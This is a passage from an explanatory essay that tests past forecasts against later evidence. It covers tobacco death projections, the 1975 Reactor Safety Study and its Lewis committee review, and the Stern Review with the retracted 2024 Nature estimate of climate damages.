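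Writers who repeated the number often kept its condition that current smoking patterns continue. *Avoidable deaths from smoking* (Jha, 2012) still projected about 10 million deaths by 2030 "on current smoking patterns", but "current" now meant 2012 instead of 1994. A smaller share of adults smoked by 2012, so the projection should have been lower unless something else had changed.

### Lung cancer as a gauge of past smoking

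Most countries have no reliable record of how much people smoked over the past fifty years. In *Mortality from tobacco in developed countries* (1992), Peto, Lopez and three colleagues used lung cancer deaths instead. Lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, so a high death rate from it is a sign of heavy smoking in the past. They compared each country's lung cancer death rates with those in a study of more than a million Americans, which had recorded whether participants smoked and what those who died had died of.

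NHS Health Scotland's *Description of method applied to calculate smoking attributable mortality* sets out the steps. Suppose 110 of every 100,000 men in their early sixties in a country die of lung cancer each year. In the American study, the rate is 10 among men who never smoked and 210 among smokers. The country's rate is therefore 100 above the never-smokers' rate, while the American smokers' rate is 200 above it, a ratio of 0.5. This means the country has as much lung cancer as if half its men had smoked like the American smokers and the other half had never smoked.

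To find the share of deaths from another disease that smoking caused, the team used this ratio as p, the share of people exposed, in the attributable-fraction formula from the reed-fever example, p(RR − 1) / (p(RR − 1) + 1). If smokers die of heart disease twice as often as people who never smoked, the relative risk RR is 2. With p = 0.5, the fraction is then 0.5/1.5, or one third.

Smokers may also differ from other people in ways that affect their health, such as how much they drink. To avoid overestimating the effect of tobacco, Peto's team halved the excess risk for every disease except lung cancer. In the example, RR − 1 falls from 1 to 0.5 and the fraction becomes 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Of 10,000 deaths from heart disease, the method attributes 2,000 to smoking instead of 3,333. Halving the excess risk lowers the fraction less for diseases that smoking makes much more common. With a relative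 risk of 11, it falls only from 83% to 71%.

The team attributed no deaths from accidents, violence or cirrhosis to smoking, and none before age 35. It estimated that smoking caused 0.9 million deaths in developed countries in 1965 and 1.7 million in 1985, and extrapolated to 2.1 million for 1995.

The ratio p can differ greatly from the share of people who smoke. Two thirds of young Chinese men were becoming smokers in the 1990s, but few older men had smoked heavily for decades, so deaths were still low. The lung cancer rate reflects this automatically, which is why Tang, Cho and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*. They found it gave lower and more stable estimates than two other indirect methods.

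The gauge is less reliable where lung cancer has other common causes. In China, many people who never smoked developed it after years of breathing coal smoke indoors. Ezzati and Lopez allowed for this when they extended the method to the whole world in *Estimates of global mortality attributable to smoking in 2000* (2003). They estimated 4.83 million deaths in 2000, with a range of 3.94 to 5.93 million. IARC's estimate for about the same year was 4 million.

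### The lower projection of 2006

*Projections of Global Mortality and Burden of Disease from 2002 to 2030* (Mathers and Loncar, 2006) used the same measure but projected it country by country, based on recent trends in cigarette consumption and lung cancer. In its main scenario, tobacco deaths would reach 6.4 million in 2015, 7.0 million in 2020 and 8.3 million in 2030. Between 2002 and 2030, they would fall by 9% in high-income countries and double elsewhere, from 3.4 million to 6.8 million.

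Mathers and Loncar attributed the difference between their projection and Peto's 10 million to recent trends in tobacco consumption, which had led them to lower their projections of lung cancer. Their optimistic and pessimistic scenarios gave 7.4 and 9.7 million deaths in 2030. This range reflects different assumptions about factors such as economic growth and has no stated probability, so it is not an uncertainty interval. They also warned of "very substantial uncertainty", since trends in consumption do not necessarily show how long or how heavily each person smokes.

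### Comparison with recent estimates

WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) gives more than 7 million deaths a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers killed by second-hand smoke. The projections did not count these non-smokers. Excluding them leaves roughly 5.5 million deaths, so the 2006 projection is further off course than the full total makes it seem.

In 2023, WHO's *Facts about tobacco* had given a total of more than 8.7 million deaths, including about 1.3 million from second-hand smoke. Estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), the source of WHO's 2026 figures, show a similar drop between editions. The 2019 edition estimated 7.69 million deaths from smoking in 2019, according to *Trends in Deaths Attributable to Smoking in China, Japan, United Kingdom*. The 2021 edition estimated 6.18 million in 2021 (95% interval 5.05 to 7.23 million), according to *Global, Regional,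 and National Burden of Smoking-Related Diseases*.

| Figure | Year it describes | Deaths | Second-hand smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 projection | About 2034 | Over 10 million | Excluded |
| 2006 projection | 2020 | 7.0 million | Excluded |
| 2006 projection | 2030 | 8.3 million | Excluded |
| GBD, 2019 edition | 2019 | 7.69 million | Excluded |
| GBD, 2021 edition | 2021 | 6.18 million | Excluded |
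| WHO page of 2023 | Recent years | Over 8.7 million | About 1.3 million |
| WHO page of 2026 | Recent years | Over 7 million | Over 1.6 million |

Smoking deaths cannot really have fallen by a fifth in two years, because they result from decades of smoking. Most of the drop in the estimate must come from changes in the model. GBD now starts from surveys of smoking instead of lung cancer rates, and combines them with relative risks for 32 health outcomes. These risks depend on how much people smoked and how long ago they quit. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) explains that each edition recalculates the whole series back to 1990 and replaces the earlier results. *Methodologies used to estimate tobacco-attributable mortality* (Pérez-Ríos and Montes, 2008) found seven methods in use and no consensus on which was best.

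The 2006 projection of 7.0 million deaths in 2020 is below GBD's 2019 figure and above its 2021 figure, so whether it looks too low or too high depends on which GBD edition is used.

Growth is better measured within a single edition of GBD. *Forecasting the effects of smoking prevalence scenarios on years of life lost* (2024), which uses the 2021 edition, gives more than 175 million smoking deaths from 1990 to 2021, or about 5.5 million a year. If deaths rose steadily to 6.18 million in 2021, they started at about 4.8 million in 1990, compared with 3 million in the Oxford projection. By this measure deaths grew by about 30% in 31 years, whereas Peto expected them to more than triple in 40. His projection for the 2020s would have been further off if he had applied the same growth to GBD's higher baseline. His low baseline, which partly offset his overestimate of growth, was partly deliberate,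 because his team had halved the excess risks.

If the same steady rise continues, smoking will kill about 6.6 million people in 2030, a fifth below the 2006 projection and a third below 10 million.

### Why tobacco deaths were easier to project

Researchers had measured how dangerous smoking was by following large groups of people for decades. In 1951, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked all the doctors in Britain what they smoked and began recording their deaths. For vCJD, by contrast, nobody knew how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to develop.

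The study's early results greatly understated the long-term risk of smoking. In the first 20 years, middle-aged smokers died at twice the rate of non-smokers, and in the next 20 years at three times the rate. Peto recalled an earlier estimate, based partly on the first 20 years, that smoking would kill "at least a quarter" of regular smokers. The longer record raised that estimate to about half. The lung cancer risk of American smokers also rose, from 10 times that of non-smokers in the 1960s to 20 times in the 1980s, presumably because more of the later smokers had smoked throughout their adult lives. A projection made in 1976 with the one-quarter estimate would have given about half as many deaths as one made with the later estimate.

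The long delay also helped forecasters, because most people who would die from smoking by 2030 already smoked in the 1990s. IARC calculated that halving, by 2020, the share of young adults who take up smoking would prevent only 10 to 20 million of the 300 million deaths projected for 2025–49. Quitting reduces deaths much sooner, and if enough adults quit to halve cigarette consumption per adult by 2020, that would prevent 100 to 150 million of those deaths. Forecasters could therefore nearly rule out a sudden jump in deaths, but they could not rule out a lower toll.

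Finally, smoking habits changed slowly. Between 1990 and 2022, the share of men who smoke fell from 40.8% to 28.5%, a relative decline of about 1% a year, and the share of women who smoke fell from 9.9% to 6.0%. An assumption that current patterns would persist therefore became inaccurate only gradually.

### How much tobacco control explains

A rough calculation suggests that the decline in smoking accounts for most of the gap between IARC's projection and GBD's latest estimate. If deaths had risen steadily from IARC's figure of 4 million in 2000 to its projected 10 million in 2030, there would have been about 8.2 million in 2021, 2 million more than GBD's figure for that year. IARC estimated that halving consumption per adult by 2020 would prevent about a third of the deaths that year. Smoking among men fell by 30%, so if the effect is proportional, the decline prevented about a fifth of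 the deaths, or 1.6 million a year.

The result could easily be too high, because part of the decline in smoking began before 2000 and part came from young people who never started, most of whom would not have died of smoking until much later. The gap between projected and estimated deaths is also uncertain. On the same path, deaths in 2019 would have been 7.8 million, close to the 7.69 million in GBD's 2019 edition, so by that measure there was almost no shortfall, even though smoking had declined. Better treatment of heart disease could also have reduced the toll, since smoking deaths are calculated as a share of all deaths from each disease.

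Britain provides more direct evidence that deaths fall when people smoke less. CTSU reports that yearly cigarette sales fell from 150 billion to 80 billion over thirty years. Smoking killed 80,000 middle-aged people there in 1965 and half as many in 1995. In contrast, Tang and colleagues found that death rates from smoking rose between 1992 and 2019 among white Americans with less than 12 years of schooling, while the rates of better-educated white Americans fell. Smoking had declined much more slowly in the less educated group, which had also shrunk by more than two thirds, so those who remained may have been poorer and less healthy to begin with.

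It is harder to tell how much of the decline in smoking came from policy. Countries adopted WHO's tobacco treaty in 2003, and progress sped up afterwards, which suggests the treaty had some effect. But people in Britain had been cutting down since the 1960s, after doctors publicised the danger, and the trends that led Mathers and Loncar to lower their projection mostly came before the treaty. Many countries also still lack strong measures. According to WHO, only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's population, tax tobacco as heavily as it recommends. Tobacco control, including public information about the danger, probably prevented many hundreds of thousands of deaths a year by 2020, but nobody has measured how much of the shortfall it explains.

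The projection of a billion tobacco deaths this century has only begun to be tested. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study's average since 1990 implies about 140 million smoking deaths in 25 years, close to the 150 million projected for 2000–24. For the next 25 years, the projection requires an average of 12 million deaths a year, about twice the present 6.2 million. If deaths stayed at the present level, the century's total would be about 620 million. GBD's researchers expect the share of people who smoke to keep falling, but they still forecast about 1.2 billion smokers in 2050 because the population is growing.

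## The 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents and its official review

Engineers had no meltdowns of nuclear power reactors to count, so they could not work out the frequency from past cases. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400. Its main estimate was one core melt for every 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

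In a core melt, the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. The fuel needs cooling even after the reactor is shut down, because radioactive decay keeps heating it.

American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could rule out only very high rates. Even if a core melted once every 70 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no melts in 200. A 1957 study for the AEC had estimated how much damage a large accident could do, but not how likely one was.

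AEC officials also wanted the study to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who discussed the plan with Rasmussen in 1972, wondered whether they dared attempt it. Earlier calculations of this kind had often produced failure rates too small to believe. The project took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

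### Building a probability from parts

Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident into failures that have been recorded often enough to estimate their probabilities, then combines those probabilities. Its two main tools are event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure and traces what could follow, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and traces back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it.

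Here is a short accident sequence with invented numbers. The event tree has three steps:

1. A cooling pipe breaks, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year.
2. Emergency cooling fails, and the core melts.
3. The containment building around the reactor fails early, which happens in one melt out of ten, and a large amount of radioactivity escapes.

A fault tree supplies the probability for step 2. Emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail or the signal that starts them fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The signal also fails 1 time in 10,000. Adding the two gives a 2 in 10,000 chance that cooling fails. The yearly chance of a melt from this sequence is therefore 1/1,000 × 2/10,000, or 1 in 5 million, and the chance of a large release is 1 in 50 million.

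Nobody could measure a probability of 1 in 50 million directly, but a few years of tests would show how often a pump fails. The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Both pumps could fail from a single cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a mechanic might leave the same valve shut on both, or a fire might burn through both sets of cables.

Suppose each pump fails 1 time in 100, and one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once. All the pumps then fail together at least 1 time in 1,000, even though each pump's own failure rate is the same as it would be without the shared cause.

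| Emergency cooling | Yearly chance of a melt, independent pumps | Yearly chance of a melt, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 850,000 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910,000 |

With two pumps, the shared cause makes a core melt about six times as likely. It also removes nearly all the benefit of adding a third pump.

Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and looked for shared causes throughout the analysis. They began with about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences and cut them to 78, first removing physically impossible combinations and then those too unlikely to affect the total. Six sequences largely determined the chance of a melt in a pressurised-water reactor, one of the two types they studied. Five of the six began with a small leak or a transient, an upset such as a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. The rupture of a large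 pipe contributed much less.

Most of the failure rates for individual parts came from other industries, such as fossil-fuel power stations. The team judged these rates uncertain by a factor of about 3 or 10 in either direction, and occasionally 30. After combining them by computer, the team gave the final probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the core-melt figure between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

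### The comparison with meteorites

At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the 100 reactors expected by about 1980 would together have a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The study found that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because many people would receive a high dose only if the containment and the weather were both unfavourable. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

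The executive summary made the results memorable by comparing them with other disasters. It estimated that 100 reactors had a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many in an American population centre.

This comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident, leaving out later deaths from cancer. A footnote disclosed the restriction, but the graphs were labelled "fatalities". According to the summary's own tables, an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, or roughly 5,000 if that rate lasted 30 years. Yet the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths was only 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so most accidents that caused that many cancers would kill fewer than ten people at first. The team argued correctly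 that the extra cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the exposed population would normally have each year, but the accident would still have caused them.

### What the Lewis committee found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study and especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics and defenders of the study. The NRC asked them to clarify the study's achievements and limits, assess how the study team had handled outside comments, examine the method in general, and recommend whether regulators should use it.

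Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a "conscientious and honest effort". They considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely, particularly to decide which safety problems to address first. The study had already helped with this by finding a valve problem that was the largest contributor to the melt risk in some reactors, and the plants concerned had dealt with it.

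The committee's main criticism was that the study had greatly understated its possible error. The reviewers were certain of this, although they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They considered a factor of 5 too small but could not say what the right factor was. Lewis later said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that Rasmussen's findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

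The clearest example is a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails 1 time in 10,000, so the probability would be 1 in a trillion if the failures were independent. If 1% of single failures involved all three rods, it would be 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two numbers, the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion.

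Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower number is right only if there are no shared causes, although the calculation was meant to allow for them. An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times the team's answer. The effect on the final result was probably much smaller. In a German reactor, every new relay in the shutdown circuit had turned out to have the same defect. NRC staff later used this evidence and found that a failure to shut down was four to five times as likely as the study had estimated.

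The study also handled a real accident poorly. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged several supposedly independent safety systems. The last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours, but workers repaired them in time. Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core, using a formula in which the valves could fail at any moment, when in fact they had run out of compressed air. The committee remarked that the same formula would give a car that had just driven 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of driving 500 miles on the next. It was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

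The team had also analysed only two reactors in detail, one of them at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (shown on the cover of Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). It applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the added uncertainty. Many of those 98 lacked a device that made a core melt after a failed shutdown a tenth as likely in the boiling-water reactor the team studied.

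Other faults made the risk look too high. The team often borrowed cautious assumptions from safety regulation and gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry. Regulatory staff at what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had thought the probabilities in the 1974 draft generally too pessimistic, although they also wanted the study to cover more kinds of accident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the results were probably quite pessimistic and could not be too optimistic by more than a factor of 4. But setting such a limit requires confidence that the study missed no important accident. Some of Lewis's committee had a "nagging uncertainty" about that, and one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify confidence in a figure far below what experience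 had shown.

The reviewers considered the executive summary a poor description of the report because it was written for the public in a soothing tone, said too little about uncertainty and invited misuse. Outside reviewers of the draft had asked the team to change "fatalities" to "early fatalities" on the graphs, but the team had not done so. The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to go from one appendix to another to find a calculation. One company that had reviewed the draft told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found were still in the final version. The committee itself found that the study had wrongly dismissed the danger of an accident contaminating a small river through groundwater, since the study's own numbers gave a level of radioactive strontium ten times the legal limit.

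The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made the more serious accusation that the team had deliberately avoided evidence of poor quality control. Internal memos showed that the team had discussed collecting only reassuring data. The committee rejected the charge of dishonesty because the person who wrote the memos had recommended against the idea, but it strongly disapproved of the team for considering it at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the review.

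### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC announced the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The NRC also no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it did not reject the rest of the study, and it supported wider use of its method. It told its staff to include the Lewis report with every copy of the study they sent out.

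Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators and shut down. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so coolant drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

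The accident began as a transient and turned into a small leak, the two kinds of event that the study had found most important for this type of reactor. The study had also emphasised human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis's committee had complained that the NRC's research and inspections did not adequately reflect these findings. By the NRC's own account, the accident kept the study from becoming irrelevant.

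The study was less successful in its treatment of the operators. The committee had warned that people might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, and this later happened at Three Mile Island. But it had also thought the study had quite likely underestimated how much operators would help.

### The core-melt figure against operating experience

Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of causes, but it was much weaker evidence about the probability of a melt. American power reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was roughly 2.5%, so the accident made the estimate look far too low.

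Adding up the reactors in operation each year gives roughly 5,200 American reactor-years by late 2026, with no further core melt in a commercial power reactor. The estimate implies 0.26 melts in that time and a 23% chance of at least one (1 − e^−0.26), so one melt is no great surprise. The verdict in 1979 was harsher partly because people tend to test an estimate just after an accident, when the record looks worst.

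The worldwide total is a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melt. Here the answer depends on how one counts.

| What one counts | Number | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American reactors that melted | 1 | 23% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted worldwide | 5 | 0.4% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The count leaves out smaller accidents in gas-cooled and experimental reactors. The 0.4% is misleading because it was calculated as if the Fukushima meltdowns were independent, although one tsunami knocked out the power to all three reactors. Even the 8% is not a fair test of Rasmussen's figure, which was for American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s. Chernobyl had a very different design, and few American plants face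 a comparable tsunami.

The American record alone is consistent with a wide range of rates. With one melt in 5,200 reactor-years, the 90% interval runs from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is wider than the study's own range. The chance of exactly one melt would be 20% if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and 35% if it were 1 in 4,000, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the higher one by less than two to one. More years of operation will not settle the question soon, because at 1 in 20,000 about 95 American reactors would have one melt every 210 years on average. The plants also keep changing. Many were modified because of Three Mile Island, so the record since then is not a test of the reactors that Rasmussen studied.

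Engineers can learn more from failures of individual systems, which are far more common. Rasmussen's team compared predicted and observed failure rates for 50 systems and reported that they agreed to within a factor of 4. But Lewis's committee noted that these were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one part with a known record. These results did not test the study's predictions for complicated systems with shared causes of failure. The comparison with meteorites is even harder to check, since it concerns accidents thousands of times rarer than a melt.

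### Later studies and standards for review

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, came out in 1990. It gave separate results and ranges for each of the five plants it covered, and used panels of specialists to estimate important quantities for which data were scarce. In June 1989, before the final version appeared, the NRC formed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the study's methods and conclusions, because it planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents. The Lewis committee, by contrast, had begun work almost two years after the final version of Rasmussen's study.

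By then plant owners were making their own risk calculations, and for some time these had no common standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC required the calculations without setting minimum requirements for them, and that they covered only damage to the reactor core and ignored used fuel stored in pools. Engineering societies published a standard in 2002. When an owner uses a risk calculation to justify a change at a plant, the NRC now expects the owner to have independent reviewers compare the calculation with the standard, and to explain how the owner dealt with the faults they found.

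## The cost of climate change: the Stern Review and a retracted estimate

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that put the harm from unchecked climate change at 5 to 20% of the world's consumption every year, now and forever. That figure depends mainly on how much weight to give losses centuries from now. In April 2024 three researchers in Potsdam estimated in *Nature* that climate change would make incomes 19% lower within 26 years than they would otherwise be, at a cost of $38 trillion a year. Faulty data from Uzbekistan had heavily affected their estimate, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025.

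### How the Stern Review reached 5 to 20%

Stern's team used PAGE2002, a model that converts emissions into warming and warming into economic losses for each region of the world. Many of its inputs are uncertain, so the team ran it about a thousand times with values drawn at random. These inputs included the risk of a catastrophe that would cost a region 5 to 20% of its GDP. The risk began once warming passed around 5°C and grew by roughly ten percentage points with each further degree.

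Each run produced a path of consumption to 2200, with losses that started small and grew. The team converted each path into a measure of wellbeing and averaged the results. It then calculated what immediate and permanent cut in consumption, by a fixed percentage, would be equally bad. The size of that cut depended on which harms and risks the team included.

| What the estimate includes | Equivalent permanent loss |
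|---|---|
| Effects on markets, such as farming and energy use | 2.1% |
| Plus the risk of catastrophe | 5.0% |
| Plus effects on health and the environment | 10.9% |
| Plus stronger feedbacks in the climate | 14.4% |
| Plus extra weight for losses in poor countries | About 20% |

The range of 5 to 20% therefore reflects how broad a list of harms is included. It is not an uncertainty interval; the 14.4% estimate alone had a 90% interval of 2.7% to 32.6%. The team had not modelled the last step, so it made a rough addition based on earlier studies.

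The figure is a permanent loss, though it is also easy to mistake for a fall in GDP by some date. In the version that gave 14.4%, the average loss was only 2.9% of output in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The model stopped in 2200, and the team assumed that losses would stay at the same percentage forever. The permanent loss is close to the loss in 2200 because the Review gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

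### The Ramsey rule

Economists often choose a discount rate with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures aversion to inequality. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If people in a hundred years are richer than we are, a dollar of damage will hurt them less.

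Stern's values give a discount rate of 0.1% + 1 × 1.3%, or 1.4%. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who had criticised World2 in 1973, preferred values that give 1.5% + 2 × 2%, or 5.5%. The table changes one term at a time to get from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's.

| Change | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's values | 1.4% | $250 billion |
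| Raise η from 1 to 2 | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| Also raise δ from 0.1% to 1.5% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Also raise growth from 1.3% to 2% | 5.5% | $5 billion |

Each change divides the result by nearly four. The first two mostly reflect disagreements about values, while the third reflects a forecast of economic growth.

The Review looked much further ahead than a century. It expressed climate losses as a percentage of consumption, so in dollars they grow with the economy. With η = 1, this growth exactly offsets the growth term in the discount rate, leaving only the 0.1%. More than 80% of the total weight then falls more than 200 years ahead, and half falls more than 690 years ahead. With Nordhaus's values, half falls within the first 20 years. In a 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus calculated that more than half of the damages came after 2800. No model can predict much about the economy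 of 2800, so most of the headline estimate rests on the assumption that losses stay constant after 2200.

### Ethics or market returns

Stern argued that the date of someone's birth is no reason to care less about them. In his view, the only good reason to discount future wellbeing is that future people may never exist. He discounted it by 0.1% a year to account for the risk that humanity dies out, which implies a chance of about 10% per century. The team chose this number for the calculation rather than deriving it from a study of threats to humanity.

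Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. At 5.5%, $5 billion grows to more than $1 trillion in a century. Spending $250 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now would therefore leave future people much poorer than investing the money for them. Stern's defenders replied that nobody will set money aside for a century and hand it to the victims of climate change. Market returns also reflect only the choices of people alive today, and mostly those with money to invest.

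Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted the low time preference but not η = 1. In a simple economy where investments earn 4%, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5% of what they produce, because (4 − 0.1)/(1 × 4) = 0.975, and no society has come close to saving that much. Raising η to 2 halves the figure. Stern's team answered that technical progress, which the simple economy lacks, would make the ideal savings rate much lower. That weakens the objection, but Dasgupta was right that a value of η can seem reasonable until someone works out its other implications.

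Nordhaus also tested how much the choice matters for policy. When he put Stern's time preference into his own model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. He then kept that time preference and raised η until the model matched market returns again, and the price fell nearly to its original level. The recommendation therefore depended much more on the overall discount rate than on time preference itself.

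### Weitzman and extreme outcomes

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman suggested that Stern might be right for the wrong reason. If nobody knows the correct discount rate, he argued, one should average the present values instead of the rates. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the present values of $250 billion and $5 billion average about $127 billion, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.45%. The result is closer to the low rate because the high rate makes the distant future nearly worthless and so adds little to the average.

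Weitzman's better-known point concerns catastrophes. If there is a 10% chance of losing $10 trillion, a 5% chance of losing $20 trillion, a 2.5% chance of losing $40 trillion and so on, each possibility adds $1 trillion to the expected loss. The total then depends entirely on where the analyst stops counting. If each probability were a quarter of the previous one instead of half, the total would never exceed $2 trillion. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. Weitzman thought the uncertainty about warming might have one, in which case the worst outcomes determine the expected loss and an estimate based on typical warming is close to useless.

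Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper that, under certain assumptions, the expected harm has no upper limit. Nordhaus objected that this result requires harm to grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and that it disappears under other reasonable assumptions. Even if he is right, estimates still depend on the largest losses, for which there is the least data. In Stern's table, adding the risk of catastrophe more than doubled the estimate, and the size of that risk was largely a guess.

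Stern (2026), in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, argues that acting on climate change costs far less than failing to act, and that the case is even stronger now because the science looks more worrying. This conclusion is more robust than the Review's estimate of the loss from inaction. The Review put the cost of strong action at around 1% of GDP a year, so even a loss far below 5% could justify it. But someone who discounts at 5.5% would still favour slower cuts at first.

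### How regional growth data gave a 19% loss

The Potsdam researchers Kotz, Levermann and Wenz avoided most of the argument about discounting by ending their projections at mid-century. *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024) compared income and weather in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. It looked for changes in a region's growth after changes in its average temperature, daily temperature variability, total rainfall, number of wet days and extreme rainfall.

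Kotz and colleagues also tested how long each effect lasted, which strongly influences the result. Suppose a region becomes permanently 1°C warmer and grows one percentage point less that year. If growth then returns to normal, income stays about 1% below its old path. If growth is also a point lower in each of the next eight years, income ends up about 9% below. They found that temperature affected growth for about eight to ten years, and they added the yearly effects together.

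Finally, they applied these relationships to projections from 21 climate models. Estimated average income in 2049 was 19% lower than it would be without further climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29% ("likely" means roughly a two-thirds chance, as in IPCC reports). With changes in average temperature alone, the estimated loss was 13%. The full loss came to $38 trillion a year, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

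People could still become richer than they are today despite a 19% loss. Income that would otherwise have doubled, for example, would rise by 62%. The paper explicitly did not offer "a prediction of future economic growth", since it held everything except the climate constant. The press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, PIK (2024), was worded less carefully, quoting Levermann on the losses that poor countries "are predicted to suffer".

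Kotz and colleagues described the world as already committed to these losses, because high and low emissions gave statistically indistinguishable results until 2049. They then compared the losses with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, about $6 trillion in 2050, and found them six times as large. This comparison is misleading as an argument for cutting emissions, because it counts harm attributable to climate change, little of which such cuts would avoid before 2049 by the paper's own estimate. Kotz and colleagues did warn that this was not a formal cost–benefit analysis, and they found that cutting emissions would bring large benefits later in the century. But *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) repeated the factor of six without the warning.

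### How one country tripled the estimate

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In the first, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) removed one country at a time from the data and recalculated the result. Most countries made little difference, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. Without Uzbekistan, however, the estimated loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050, and from 62% to 23% by 2100 under high emissions.

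In the data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000 and rose by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's yearly growth had stayed between −0.2% and 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the false collapse to the figures for 1995–1999, which were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistical agency, so output appeared to plunge when the source changed. This change does not explain the rise in 2010.

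A made-up example shows how so few figures can distort an estimate. It has 10,000 yearly growth figures from regions where temperature has no effect on growth. Temperatures typically differ from normal by 0.5°C and growth by 5 percentage points, so chance alone would produce an apparent effect of about 0.1 points per degree. If 12 regions of one country falsely show a 90% fall in output in a year that was 1°C warmer than normal, those figures, about 0.1% of the data, create an apparent loss of 0.43 points per degree, over four times what chance would produce.

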